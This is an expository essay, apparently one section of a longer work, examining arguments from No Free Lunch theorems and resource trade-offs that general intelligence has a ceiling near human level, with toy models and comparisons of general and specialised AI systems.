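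### Who has made the argument

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said we know this "for a fact" from the No Free Lunch theorem, which he summed up as "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He added that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. The rest of the essay gives other arguments, such as that every mind depends on its body and culture. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

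Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) still cites the theorem, but points out that "every possible problem" refers to a uniform distribution, which is nothing like the tasks our universe contains. He describes humans as general only in a limited sense, and sees no reason in principle to treat how efficiently humans learn as an upper bound. The theorem therefore no longer supports a limit near human intelligence.

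Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 on *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. He called our apparent generality "simply an illusion", according to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025). The reasons the article reports are examples rather than a theorem: computers easily beat us at chess, calculators do sums faster and more accurately, and many animals do some things better than we do.

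The theorem appears again in a 2026 paper that LeCun wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of artificial general intelligence to be feasible, consistent and assessable. They argue that definitions covering everything computable are not feasible, because no single algorithm "works best for every problem" and because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. Definitions modelled on humans avoid this objection, but they reject those as inconsistent, on the grounds that the word "general" is being applied to something that isn't general.

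They recommend aiming for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They don't infer from the theorems that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, but their readers might, and the inference still needs testing.

### A scale on which everybody gets the same score

Suppose an exam has a hundred yes-or-no questions about things nobody has observed, and the examiner tosses a coin to decide each correct answer. Every candidate will get 50 on average, including Einstein, a worm whose wriggles to the left and right are counted as "yes" and "no", somebody who guesses at random, and somebody who tries to fail.

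If we define intelligence as average performance over all possible problems, weighted equally, then its upper bound is chance-level performance. But that is also its lower bound, so the same reasoning would show that no possible mind could be less intelligent than Einstein. This average is no evidence of a limit on intelligence, because it doesn't reflect differences in ability that we already know exist.

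Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, describes two ways of weighting problems under which the concept of general intelligence makes sense. One is the universal distribution. The other sorts tasks by difficulty, treats all *solutions* of a given difficulty as equally likely, and adds up an agent's results over a range of difficulties. Under this second weighting, some agents can be better than others in general. He attributes to a 2009 work by Edmonds the conclusion that the concept is impossible if every output of a problem is equally likely.

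People who do well on some of the abstract tests that psychologists set usually do well on others, which Hernández-Orallo calls one of the most replicated findings about human intelligence. If the correct answers were random, as in the coin-toss exam, a good result on one test wouldn't help predict the next. The correlation shows that the tests have something in common that a mind can be good or bad at, but because people chose the tests, it doesn't show that human ability extends to every computable task.

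The theorem is also weaker than its users sometimes suppose, because it allows an algorithm to outperform random search on most problems. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, a commenter who disagreed with the essay but wanted to put its case fairly wrote that no intelligent algorithm does this. For a counterexample, suppose there are ten boxes, each empty or holding a silver or gold coin, and a searcher may open one box and wants a coin of either kind. Opening a random box succeeds with a probability equal to the share of boxes that hold coins. Always opening box 1 succeeds whenever box 1 holds a coin, which it does in two thirds of the arrangements. In those arrangements it beats random search unless all ten boxes hold coins. It therefore does better than random search on about 65% of all arrangements and worse on about 33%. The two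 methods have the same average success rate because the average margin when box 1 does worse is about twice the average margin when it does better.

There is nothing clever about box 1, but a theorem about averages can't support a claim about "most" problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on a different claim, that no algorithm is best on every problem. This is true, but a definition of intelligence as a weighted average doesn't require any agent to be best at everything, just as a decathlete can win overall after losing the sprint. They classify Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because strong ability in all computable environments would need unlimited resources. However, the definition gives every agent a score, including the weak ones, and a finite program can come as close to the maximum as we like. They are right that nobody will build an agent near the maximum, but that is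 because it may take a table too large for the universe to hold, not because of the No Free Lunch theorem.

### What breadth costs a predictor

In his essay, Chollet infers from the theorem that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. Yudkowsky answers that some problems are much broader than others, and explains this using predictors of coin flips.

The narrowest predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. *Laplace's rule* learns the bias instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

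(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half before any flips, five sixths after four heads in a row, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A person can also notice a pattern in the order of the flips, such as one head followed by two tails over and over, which Laplace's rule can't represent. The table shows how often each of these predictors guesses correctly after several hundred flips, compared with one that guesses at random. On each later flip, they guess the side they give the higher probability.

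| Predictor | 73% heads | 7% heads | Head, tail, tail, repeating | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "73% heads" | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule plus pattern-spotting | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

Each of the last two predictors does at least as well as the one above it in all four worlds, and better in at least one. Over all possible sequences of flips, every predictor still averages 50%. The pattern-spotter's success is offset in worlds where a pattern continues for hundreds of flips and then reverses as often as it goes on. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI adds a still more general predictor, Solomonoff's incomputable method, which can learn any sequence that a short program can generate.

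We can measure how much Laplace's rule loses on some sequences by calculating the probability it gives in advance to the whole sequence. Suppose a coin comes up heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 flips. Someone who always predicts 50% gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Laplace's rule gives it a probability about 25 times smaller, so the rule does worse, as it must on some sequences. But if the coin comes up heads 1,000 times in a row, Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,001, about 10²⁹⁸ times higher than always predicting 50% does.

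This uneven trade is possible because each predictor has a total probability of 1 to spread over all the sequences. Laplace's rule shifts some of it from the evenly mixed sequences to the lopsided ones. There are so many mixed sequences that each loses only a little. The rule would lose slightly in a world of fair coin tosses, but it gains enormously in a world with biased coins.

Yudkowsky also warns that proving *some* amount of a thing is necessary doesn't prove that a *large* amount is. He makes the point about experience, but it applies equally to inductive bias. The theorems show that a learner needs some assumptions, but not that those assumptions must be as narrow as "73% heads" or those of an octopus.

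A learner can sometimes revise even a strong initial assumption. Chollet asks whether a newborn human brain could control the body of an octopus, given that it comes with expectations about hands and a moving head. Yudkowsky replies that the part of the brain that controls movement might be like the 73% predictor, which never learns anything else, or like Laplace's rule started with 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails. The second learner also starts at 73%, but if the coin lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate will fall to about 13% after a thousand flips and below 8% after ten thousand. Experiments are needed to find out which of these the brain resembles, because no theorem about all possible problems can settle it.

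### The argument would rule out humans too

A quick test of an argument against superhuman intelligence is to apply it to an existing difference in intelligence. Yudkowsky asks why the No Free Lunch argument doesn't also rule out humans performing much better than chimpanzees. The theorem applies to chimpanzees, humans and machines alike, so if it prevents machines from being generally more intelligent than humans, it also prevents humans from being generally more intelligent than chimpanzees. Yet humans can do things chimpanzees can't, such as travel to the Moon. AISafety.info likewise points out that the theorems haven't stopped people from discovering and using the regularities of our universe in their research.

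Evolution never prepared humans for the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that they could still cope there because it has enough in common with the Earth at a deep level. Electrons have the same charge there, so what people learned on Earth about metals, air and motion continued to apply. In a universe where past measurements had no bearing on future ones, an astronaut would do no better on the Moon than an octopus.

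Someone who defends the argument can accept the comparison and insist that humans are not more intelligent than chimpanzees in any absolute sense, only better suited to the problems our world presents, including the new ones. This position is consistent, and it is close to what Chollet wrote about the octopus. But it no longer implies a limit on machines, because a machine could also be better suited to those problems than we are. On the wording, Yudkowsky replies that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who objects to calling this a gap in intelligence may call it something else.

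"General" can mean "good at everything a mathematician can define" or "good at most of what our universe is likely to contain". The theorem applies only to the first meaning, and neither humans nor a superintelligence need be general in that sense. The argument seems to set a limit only if the meaning of "general" changes partway through. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to earlier sceptics about superintelligence, also argues that no agent can solve every conceivable problem and that this does not limit superintelligence.

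The comparison with chimpanzees defeats arguments that treat all minds alike, but it can't show that machines will surpass us. An obstacle such as a physical limit on computation could apply only above the human level, and an argument for that would have to be judged separately. Yudkowsky writes that he is assessing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was blunter and called the use of the theorem to establish limits on AI "not a promising sign".

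### General or universal

Demis Hassabis answered LeCun within days of the podcast, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides of the exchange. Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. But he argued that brains and the large models behind today's AI systems are general "in the Turing Machine sense", meaning that their architectures could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

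A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and some Turing machines are *universal*, which means they can run any program that any computer can. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same by following the instructions one at a time. Hassabis is right in that respect, and it is useful to distinguish being able to take up any task from already being good at all of them.

But being able to run any program doesn't mean being able to find the right one. Legg's theorem about prediction shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, however much time, memory and data it has. If a brain works like a computer program, there are computable patterns that it would never learn from observation alone. It could follow someone else's explanation of such a pattern, but then the other person would have done the learning. So "capable of learning anything computable",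 read literally, is too strong for any single fixed program. The weaker claim that a person could carry out any computable task given the right instructions still holds.

That weaker claim implies little about intelligence, because a washing machine's chip would also meet the standard with unlimited memory. Humans and machines can also meet it and still differ greatly in practice. If a computer performs a billion steps a second and a person performs one, the person will need about 32 years to repeat what the computer does in a second.

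Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar argument in reply to Hassabis. They doubt that brains are approximately universal, and argue that even if they are, a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They also deny having confused generality with universality, because they think humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense.

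There are 2²⁸⁹, or about 10⁸⁷, possible black-and-white pictures that are 17 dots wide and 17 high. A rule that labels each picture "yes" or "no" is one problem. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so the only way to store one is to list about 10⁸⁷ labels. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no brain could store even one typical rule, and the rules a brain could store are a tiny fraction of the total.

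No computer could either. Every physical system, whether it is a worm, a person or a machine the size of a planet, is confined to the rare rules that it can represent compactly. Those rules include "the picture shows a letter A" and practically everything else anybody has ever wanted to know. We can't infer from the size of this sliver how well a mind can do within it, or whether there is a ceiling.

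LeCun said that humans "suck" at chess because we don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. His example shows that on at least one task that humans care about, the human level is well below what is possible, which counts against a ceiling at our level. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, and aeroplanes too, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This shows that a brain which evolved under one set of conditions can be useful in very different ones, as the comparison with the Moon also showed.

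They agree about the theorem, and much of their dispute is about terminology. In a talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called "artificial general intelligence" "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised, and said his group preferred "advanced machine intelligence". Goldfeder and colleagues consider imitating humans far too modest a goal. They answer the objection that they are only quibbling over words by arguing that the name of a field's goal matters, because people who believe humans are general may aim no higher than imitating them.

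The two men do disagree about the future, but for other reasons. Hassabis said at a Google conference in 2026 that he thinks artificial general intelligence is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong way to build it. But he has also discussed what would happen if AI became far more capable than people, and he expects we would stay in charge.

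### A stronger theorem that nobody has proved

Although the No Free Lunch argument fails, some other theorem might still limit general intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, raised this possibility in a forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He considers the existing theorems uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that does well in every environment. But he asks, "what if a more general restrictive theorem were true?" Perhaps, he suggests, it is very hard for one system to do well across many realistic domains, and a generalist is always pitifully inadequate compared with a specialist.

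Armstrong's evidence was that researchers had expected chess, quiz shows and driving to require general intelligence, and each time a narrow system had been enough. That evidence is much weaker now that a single language model can write software and prove theorems. But the idea doesn't depend on those examples, and Armstrong offered it as a possibility to keep in mind while remaining convinced that general intelligence is possible.

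He later added a toy model. An intelligence has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each from 0 to 100, and its power is the three numbers multiplied together. Suppose the following designs take equal effort to build:

| Abilities | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Although multiplying the abilities favours balance, the specialist still has more power, because the same effort can raise a single ability so far. The obvious remedy is to connect specialists to one another. A perfect combination of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes that the two work together so badly that the result is only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than the 2,500 of either specialist alone.

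The model shows that his idea is coherent, but the conclusion comes entirely from the assumed effort needed to build each system. If the same effort could build a generalist with 14 in each ability, it would win with a power of 2,744. The model also has no low ceiling, since more effort can raise power to a million, when all three abilities reach 100. Armstrong himself inferred that the most dangerous AI might be a specialist with a bare minimum of general ability.

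In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, pointed out that people have specialised in thousands of fields, including chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced any animal with a built-in talent for them. Anyone who thinks that building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is a poor way to get a good chemist has to explain this. Armstrong answered that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that human power took a long time to accumulate. He also suggested that human abilities might be correlated only because of how our brains are built, so an AI's abilities need not be. That could be true, but it would be a fact about particular designs, and a limit derived from the theorems would have to apply to every design.

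Another commenter pointed out that for prediction there is already a very good way to combine specialists, the *weighted majority* method. A forecaster consults N specialists on a series of yes-or-no questions, gives them all a weight of 1, and follows whichever side has more weight. After each question, the forecaster halves the weight of every specialist who was wrong. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. A specialist who has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and this can't be more than the total. After M mistakes by the forecaster, therefore,

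(1/2)ᵐ ≤ N × (3/4)ᴹ,

which means that M is at most about 2.41 × (m + log₂ N).

If there are a thousand specialists and the best of them is wrong 20 times, the forecaster will be wrong at most 72 times, however many questions there are. With a million specialists, the limit rises only to 96. These limits hold for every possible sequence of answers. They don't conflict with the No Free Lunch theorem, because when the answers are random, the forecaster and the best specialist are both wrong about half the time. Not knowing in advance which specialist to trust adds surprisingly few mistakes, at least if the forecaster can consult them all.

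Armstrong replied that the hard part is combining specialists in *different* areas. Somebody planning an expedition like Columbus's must decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting ships and testing the crew, and each decision affects the others. A voting rule doesn't help, because the specialists are answering different questions. The commenter answered that all prediction reduces in principle to predicting a string of 0s and 1s. Armstrong doubted that this helps in practice, since people don't learn to get on with each other that way. He seems right that the weighted majority method doesn't solve the expedition problem, but nobody in the discussion gives a reason to think the problem can't be solved well.

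A theorem of the kind Armstrong imagined would have to specify its environments, budget and ceiling. The environments would have to resemble the real world, which has stable laws and recurring patterns. If the theorem gave most of the weight to worlds as random as coin tosses, it would just restate the No Free Lunch theorem. Whoever stated it would also need a reason for choosing the environments other than that generalists do badly in them.

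The theorem would also have to set a finite budget. Armstrong wondered whether every computable version of AIXI might be bound to perform poorly. Without a budget they are not, because Leike and Hutter's finite tables come as close to AIXI's score as we like. The theorem would also have to cover combinations, such as a network of specialists or a program that writes a new specialist for each task, or it would limit only one way of designing a mind. Armstrong lists both as strong counterarguments to his own suggestion.

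Finally, the theorem would have to put the ceiling at a number, or at least at a level we could compare with known performance. Proving that a specialist can always beat a generalist isn't enough, because the gap might be tiny, or the generalist might lose to every specialist and still be far better than any human. The ceiling can't be below what an ordinary human achieves across these environments, because something with the size and energy supply of a brain can already achieve it. To put the ceiling near human level, the theorem would have to show that very little improvement is possible on the brain, which evolved to solve other problems.

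Of the results proved so far, Legg's theorem that very general predictors must be very complex comes closest to limiting general intelligence, because it does not rely on a uniform average. But it sets no ceiling, since a larger predictor can have the complexity that greater generality requires.

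## Whether being good at more tasks must cost performance

One argument that general intelligence has a limit starts from the fact that every mind has limited resources. Resources that a mind uses for one skill aren't available for another, so perhaps a mind that does many things must do each of them less well. This argument doesn't rely on a theorem about all possible problems. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued along these lines in a 2017 essay against superintelligence, which he later updated on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. Goldfeder and colleagues use a similar argument to recommend specialised AI.

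### Hoel's superorganism

Hoel accepts that the No Free Lunch theorems are true but doesn't want to rely on them, because they don't account for how likely each problem is. He proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that would apply to evolution, learning and engineering. Roughly, the principle is that adapting something to do better at one task makes it worse at others. He prefers to see each intelligence as adapted to its own niche among all the possible problems, rather than see intelligence as a single scale that runs from rocks through mice and Einstein to something godlike.

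Hoel's main argument is an analogy with a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whichever species does best there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade (a famously hardy microscopic animal), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks such a creature could never exist, even if it had to cope only with environments that are likely on Earth. In his view, a mutation that helps in one environment will often, and perhaps always, do harm in others, which is why evolution never arrives at a final form. Similarly, he argues, no single brain could play perfect Go and also spot two matching pixels on a noisy television screen, tell a funny story and quickly factor huge numbers.

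Hoel adds that even if somebody built a general intelligence that did fairly well at everything, it would lose to specialists that had given up some abilities to maximise others. He thought this was already happening to people, who are generalists, as narrow AI systems took over their tasks.

The superorganism must beat every specialist at its own speciality. A machine could fail to do this and still be far more intelligent than we are. One of Hoel's readers suggested in a comment that there may be no best intelligence, only a large class of intelligences with different strengths and weaknesses, all of which may be far above us. The reader compared this to speed. Nothing can travel faster than light, but a machine can be much slower than light and still very fast by human standards.

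In his reply on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel doesn't deny that some minds are better than others, but he says that intelligence, like fitness, has no highest peak. He also distinguishes "superhuman intelligence", which he considers possible, from superintelligence, by which he means something close to an all-knowing genie. But a machine could fall well short of that and still be a superintelligence in the usual sense.

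In a later note to the essay, Hoel still holds to the principle but concedes that a single system can now do very well at several tasks without switching between separate modules. He expects to see general AI equal to a human in his lifetime, but doubts it will have genie-like powers.

Organisms may also be a poor guide to software. An animal carries all its traits at once, so the thick fur that helps it in winter is still there in summer. The reader argued that a computer could instead rearrange itself for each task. Hoel answered that this is like strapping a corkscrew to a sledgehammer, then adding every other tool, and expecting the result to do everything well. The reader replied that a computer needn't carry its tools with it, because its circuits have nothing to do with chess until someone runs a chess program. A key-copying machine can likewise produce a vast number of different keys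 without containing a separate machine for each.

It seems that a system can add skills without getting worse at others if it can pick them up or write them down when it needs them. But a neural network learns many skills by adjusting the same connections, so learning one might make it worse at another. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

### Dividing a budget among more and more tasks

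Goldfeder and colleagues state the resource argument more precisely. As a system divides finite energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so they expect a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks to do better. They see the same pressure in nature, where a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them, and in business, where competition eliminates companies that fall below their market's standard.

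A simple model makes it possible to check what follows from this. Suppose performance on a task is the square root of the budget spent on it, where the budget could be energy, money or computing time. Then 100 units spent on a single task give a score of 10. If a generalist divides 100 units equally among n tasks, its score on each is

√(100/n) = 10/√n.

The system scores 5 on each task when there are four tasks, 1 when there are a hundred, and 0.01 when there are a million. As Goldfeder and colleagues say, the score on each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

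But the specialists may have smaller budgets than the generalist. Suppose four specialists have 16 units each, and each spends all of it on a different task. They score 4, so the generalist with 100 units beats each specialist at that specialist's task. It can do this whenever its budget is more than n times each specialist's. In this example, the generalist also has more than all the specialists combined, 100 units against 64. If the specialists shared 100 units equally, they would have 25 each and score the same as the generalist. In this model, then, a generalist loses to a specialist that spends the same total budget on one task, but it does no worse than a team of specialists whose combined budget equals its own.

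Another of Hoel's readers argued similarly that if a computer had 10,000 times the calculating power of a human brain, losses of efficiency would hardly matter for most tasks. If it used its power as efficiently as a brain does, it could work on 10,000 unrelated tasks at once and still give each one as much power as a person using their whole brain.

Whether it is better to specialise also depends on what we want to maximise. The generalist's scores add up to 10√n, which is 10 for one task, 20 for four and 100 for a hundred. Each score falls as tasks are added, but the total rises because the first few units given to a task raise performance most. If performance were the square of the units given to a task, 100 units would yield 10,000 in total on one task but 2,500 over four, so specialising would be better. The finite-energy argument doesn't establish whether real tasks have diminishing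 or increasing returns.

A system could also divide its budget unequally, spending half on the task that matters most, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after that, and so on. With 100 units, its first four scores would be about 7.1, 5, 3.5 and 2.5. Every task would get something even if the list were infinite, and adding tasks to the end would not lower the earlier scores. Tasks far down the list would get almost nothing, but a measure such as the Legg–Hutter score gives most of its weight to a small number of simple environments anyway.

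### When part of the budget serves every task

So far, nothing learned for one task has been any use for another. People don't have to learn to read again for every subject they study. Suppose that the first 36 units that any task needs always buy the same basic skills, such as reading and arithmetic. A generalist with 100 units can pay for these once and divide the remaining 64 among its n tasks, so its score on each is

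√(36 + 64/n).

| Number of tasks | Score on each, nothing shared | Score on each, 36 units shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

The score now never falls below 6, however many tasks we add. The 36 is invented, but if any amount c above zero serves every task, the score can't fall below √c.

Sharing also gives the generalist an advantage over a team of specialists with the same total number of units. Four specialists with 25 units each still score 5, because each has to use some of its units on the basic skills, while the generalist scores 7.2 on all four tasks. To match it, each specialist would need 52 units, or 208 altogether. A single specialist with all 100 units still beats the generalist at its one task, by 10 to 7.2, so breadth lowers performance even here. But the loss from each additional task soon becomes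 tiny.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. Their limit of zero is right for tasks that have nothing in common, which is true of most problems a mathematician can define. But it doesn't follow for the tasks people care about, because these involve the same physical world, languages and mathematics.

### The frontier at each budget

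With two tasks and nothing shared, an agent that uses its whole budget B gets scores x and y such that

x² + y² = B.

For a budget of 100, the possible pairs of scores include (10, 0), (8, 6), (7.1, 7.1) and (0, 10). The pairs form a curve called a *frontier*, on which an agent can raise one score only by lowering the other. So Hoel is right, in this model, that no design is best for a given budget.

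If the budget increases to 400, an agent that divides it equally scores (14.1, 14.1), which is better on both tasks than anything on the first frontier, including both specialists. With 10,000 units, an even split gives (70.7, 70.7). There is a trade-off at every budget, but it doesn't limit how far a larger budget can move the frontier. An upper bound would require a separate reason why the budget can't grow or why increasing it eventually stops helping, as happens in tic-tac-toe once somebody plays perfectly.

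An agent can also be well below its frontier. One that scores (3, 3) with 100 units is wasting most of them, and a better design could improve both scores with the same 100 units. Hoel's first reader thought humans might be a long way from the frontier. Even if we are on it, evolution may have put us at an unhelpful point, because it selected our ancestors for abilities such as throwing stones at mammoths. A machine could give up that ability and be better at predicting the stock market. Hoel agreed that the abilities evolution selected for aren't the most useful ones in the modern world.

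### Evidence from narrow systems

Hoel supported his principle with a chart from research by Julian Togelius, who studies intelligence by building programs that play video games. No program in the chart did well on all the games, although the games were fairly similar. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a 2015 competition in which 23 programs played 49 simple games that were new to them. It reports that different programs were best at different games.

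This is weak evidence that being good at more tasks reduces performance. A program fails to dominate if it loses just one of the 49 games. Suppose one program had a 95% chance of coming top in each game. If the results were independent, it would come top in all 49 only about 8% of the time. We would therefore expect to find no dominant program even if one were much better than the rest overall. The competition also compared only the programs that people submitted, so its results don't show what the best possible program could do.

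Goldfeder and colleagues cite more direct evidence from *negative transfer*, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. It happens when tasks have to share limited capacity, or when the changes one task requires undo those another requires. They also point to models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They regard the use of this design as an admission that a single uniform system can't do everything equally well.

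These are good reasons to expect some specialisation inside a capable system. But a model with specialised parts is still one model, and a claim about the most intelligent possible agent has to cover such models too. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at folding proteins unless it recovers specialisation internally, for example by routing. They also favour combining specialists into larger systems. Their advice may be good engineering, but the exception for internal specialisation makes it a much weaker argument for an upper bound on intelligence.

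In at least one experiment, learning to fold proteins made a general model better at other things. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on the shapes of 1,000 proteins, partly through questions such as whether two parts of a protein touch. The model then improved on all ten tests of other skills, including spatial puzzles, networks and chemistry, and its average score rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. Training it on mismatched answers instead lowered the average by about a quarter of a percentage point. Training it on answers calculated from randomly placed points raised the average by 0.9 percentage points, so practice with any consistent geometry seems to help a little.

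The gains are modest, and Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family, did not benefit from the protein questions. Liu and colleagues also note that specialised training sometimes leaves a model's other abilities unchanged or makes them worse. Still, the model stayed almost the same size and no test score fell, which suggests the original model was below its frontier. This is probably common, because nobody knows how to train a model so well that it can improve at one task only by getting worse at another.

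### Proteins and the general models of 2026

Protein folding is also Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a specialist's success. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, became far more accurate than earlier methods by concentrating on that one task. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that as computing power grows, designers will need to know less about proteins to build such a system, but they think the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins.

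General models have since become good at several kinds of protein work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that these models design new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, some of the designs attached to each of five targets. Articles on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026) and the Japanese site oaoage (*OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, 2026) give figures that allow a comparison with specialised systems.

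| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a chosen overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Designing small proteins that attach to a target, in the laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |

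The general models did better on the three computer-scored tasks, though the 43.7% came from an unreleased model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same task. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs attached to their targets, 18 of them to a single target. RFdiffusion's 19% comes from its original paper, so the two success rates are only roughly comparable. GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes for these designs, while specialised models supplied the amino acids and chose which candidates to test. oaoage adds that the general models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is AlphaFold's task, and that memorised answers may have affected some of the computer-scored results.

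Results are similar for ranking variants of a protein by how well they will work. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports a benchmark of thirteen general models on 276 such tasks, without tools. The best one outperformed most predictors that use only the sequence, but did worse than the leading specialist. The specialists are improving too. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) introduces one that scores 0.556 out of a possible 1 on a standard set of these tasks, 0.038 above the previous record.

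A specialist model's lead over a general one can also be small. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. According to figures collected by the website prg-sh, it scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while the general model GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%.

Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that the best system for a particular task is still often a specialist. But general models have improved too. OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra set records in mathematics and science and also improved greatly at computer security. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. We would expect gains in several fields at once if larger budgets were moving the frontier outward, or if better methods were bringing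 models closer to it, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

A general model may also be able to build the specialised tools it needs. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio states in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model excelled at reproducing published AI tools for biology. Hoel's reader imagined a computer that writes a chess program only when it needs one. A system that can do the same for biology doesn't need to hold every specialised skill in its own parameters, although it still has to use some of its resources to build and run the tools.

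## Limits from computation, physics and diminishing returns

The No Free Lunch theorems don't set a ceiling on intelligence in a world like ours, and neither does the need to divide a budget among tasks. Other limits would apply to any mind. No program can answer certain questions, some problems take too long to solve, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy or matter can do. Progress might also slow long before it reaches any of these limits. The important question is how far above the human level each limit lies.

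### Questions that no program can answer

The *halting problem* is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. We could then write another program that gives its own code to H, then stops if H answers "runs forever" and runs forever if H answers "stops". H is wrong about this program either way, so H can't exist.

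This limit applies equally to a superintelligence and a laptop. It also applies to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Genewein and colleagues describe the assumption that computers can simulate physical processes as widely accepted, though they mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve physics no computer can simulate.

Under the theorem, agents can still settle particular cases, and some may settle far more than others. The Busy Beaver numbers are an example. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell whether an n-state machine ever stops from a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. No program can therefore compute BB(n) for every n.

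Researchers proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870. According to Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), Elliot Glazer has proved that the standard axioms of set theory can't determine BB(230), so no mind, however intelligent, can derive it from them. The first BB number the axioms can't determine is somewhere between BB(6) and BB(230), and a more intelligent mind than ours might work out many of the numbers in between, or hardly any.

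### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can. Once a computer can run every program, a better one can only run them faster or store more. Deutsch thinks our ancestors crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create explanations. He concludes that other minds could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and that we can get more of both by using computers.

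If Deutsch is right, there is a ceiling on what minds can understand, and we have already reached it. But minds can still differ greatly in speed. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word does about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one. A person doing one operation a second with pencil and paper, without sleeping, would need about 6,300 years. Writing out the parameters, at 500 to a sheet, would take a stack of paper about 20 kilometres high. The person might also not understand the resulting word, if it was in a language they couldn't read.

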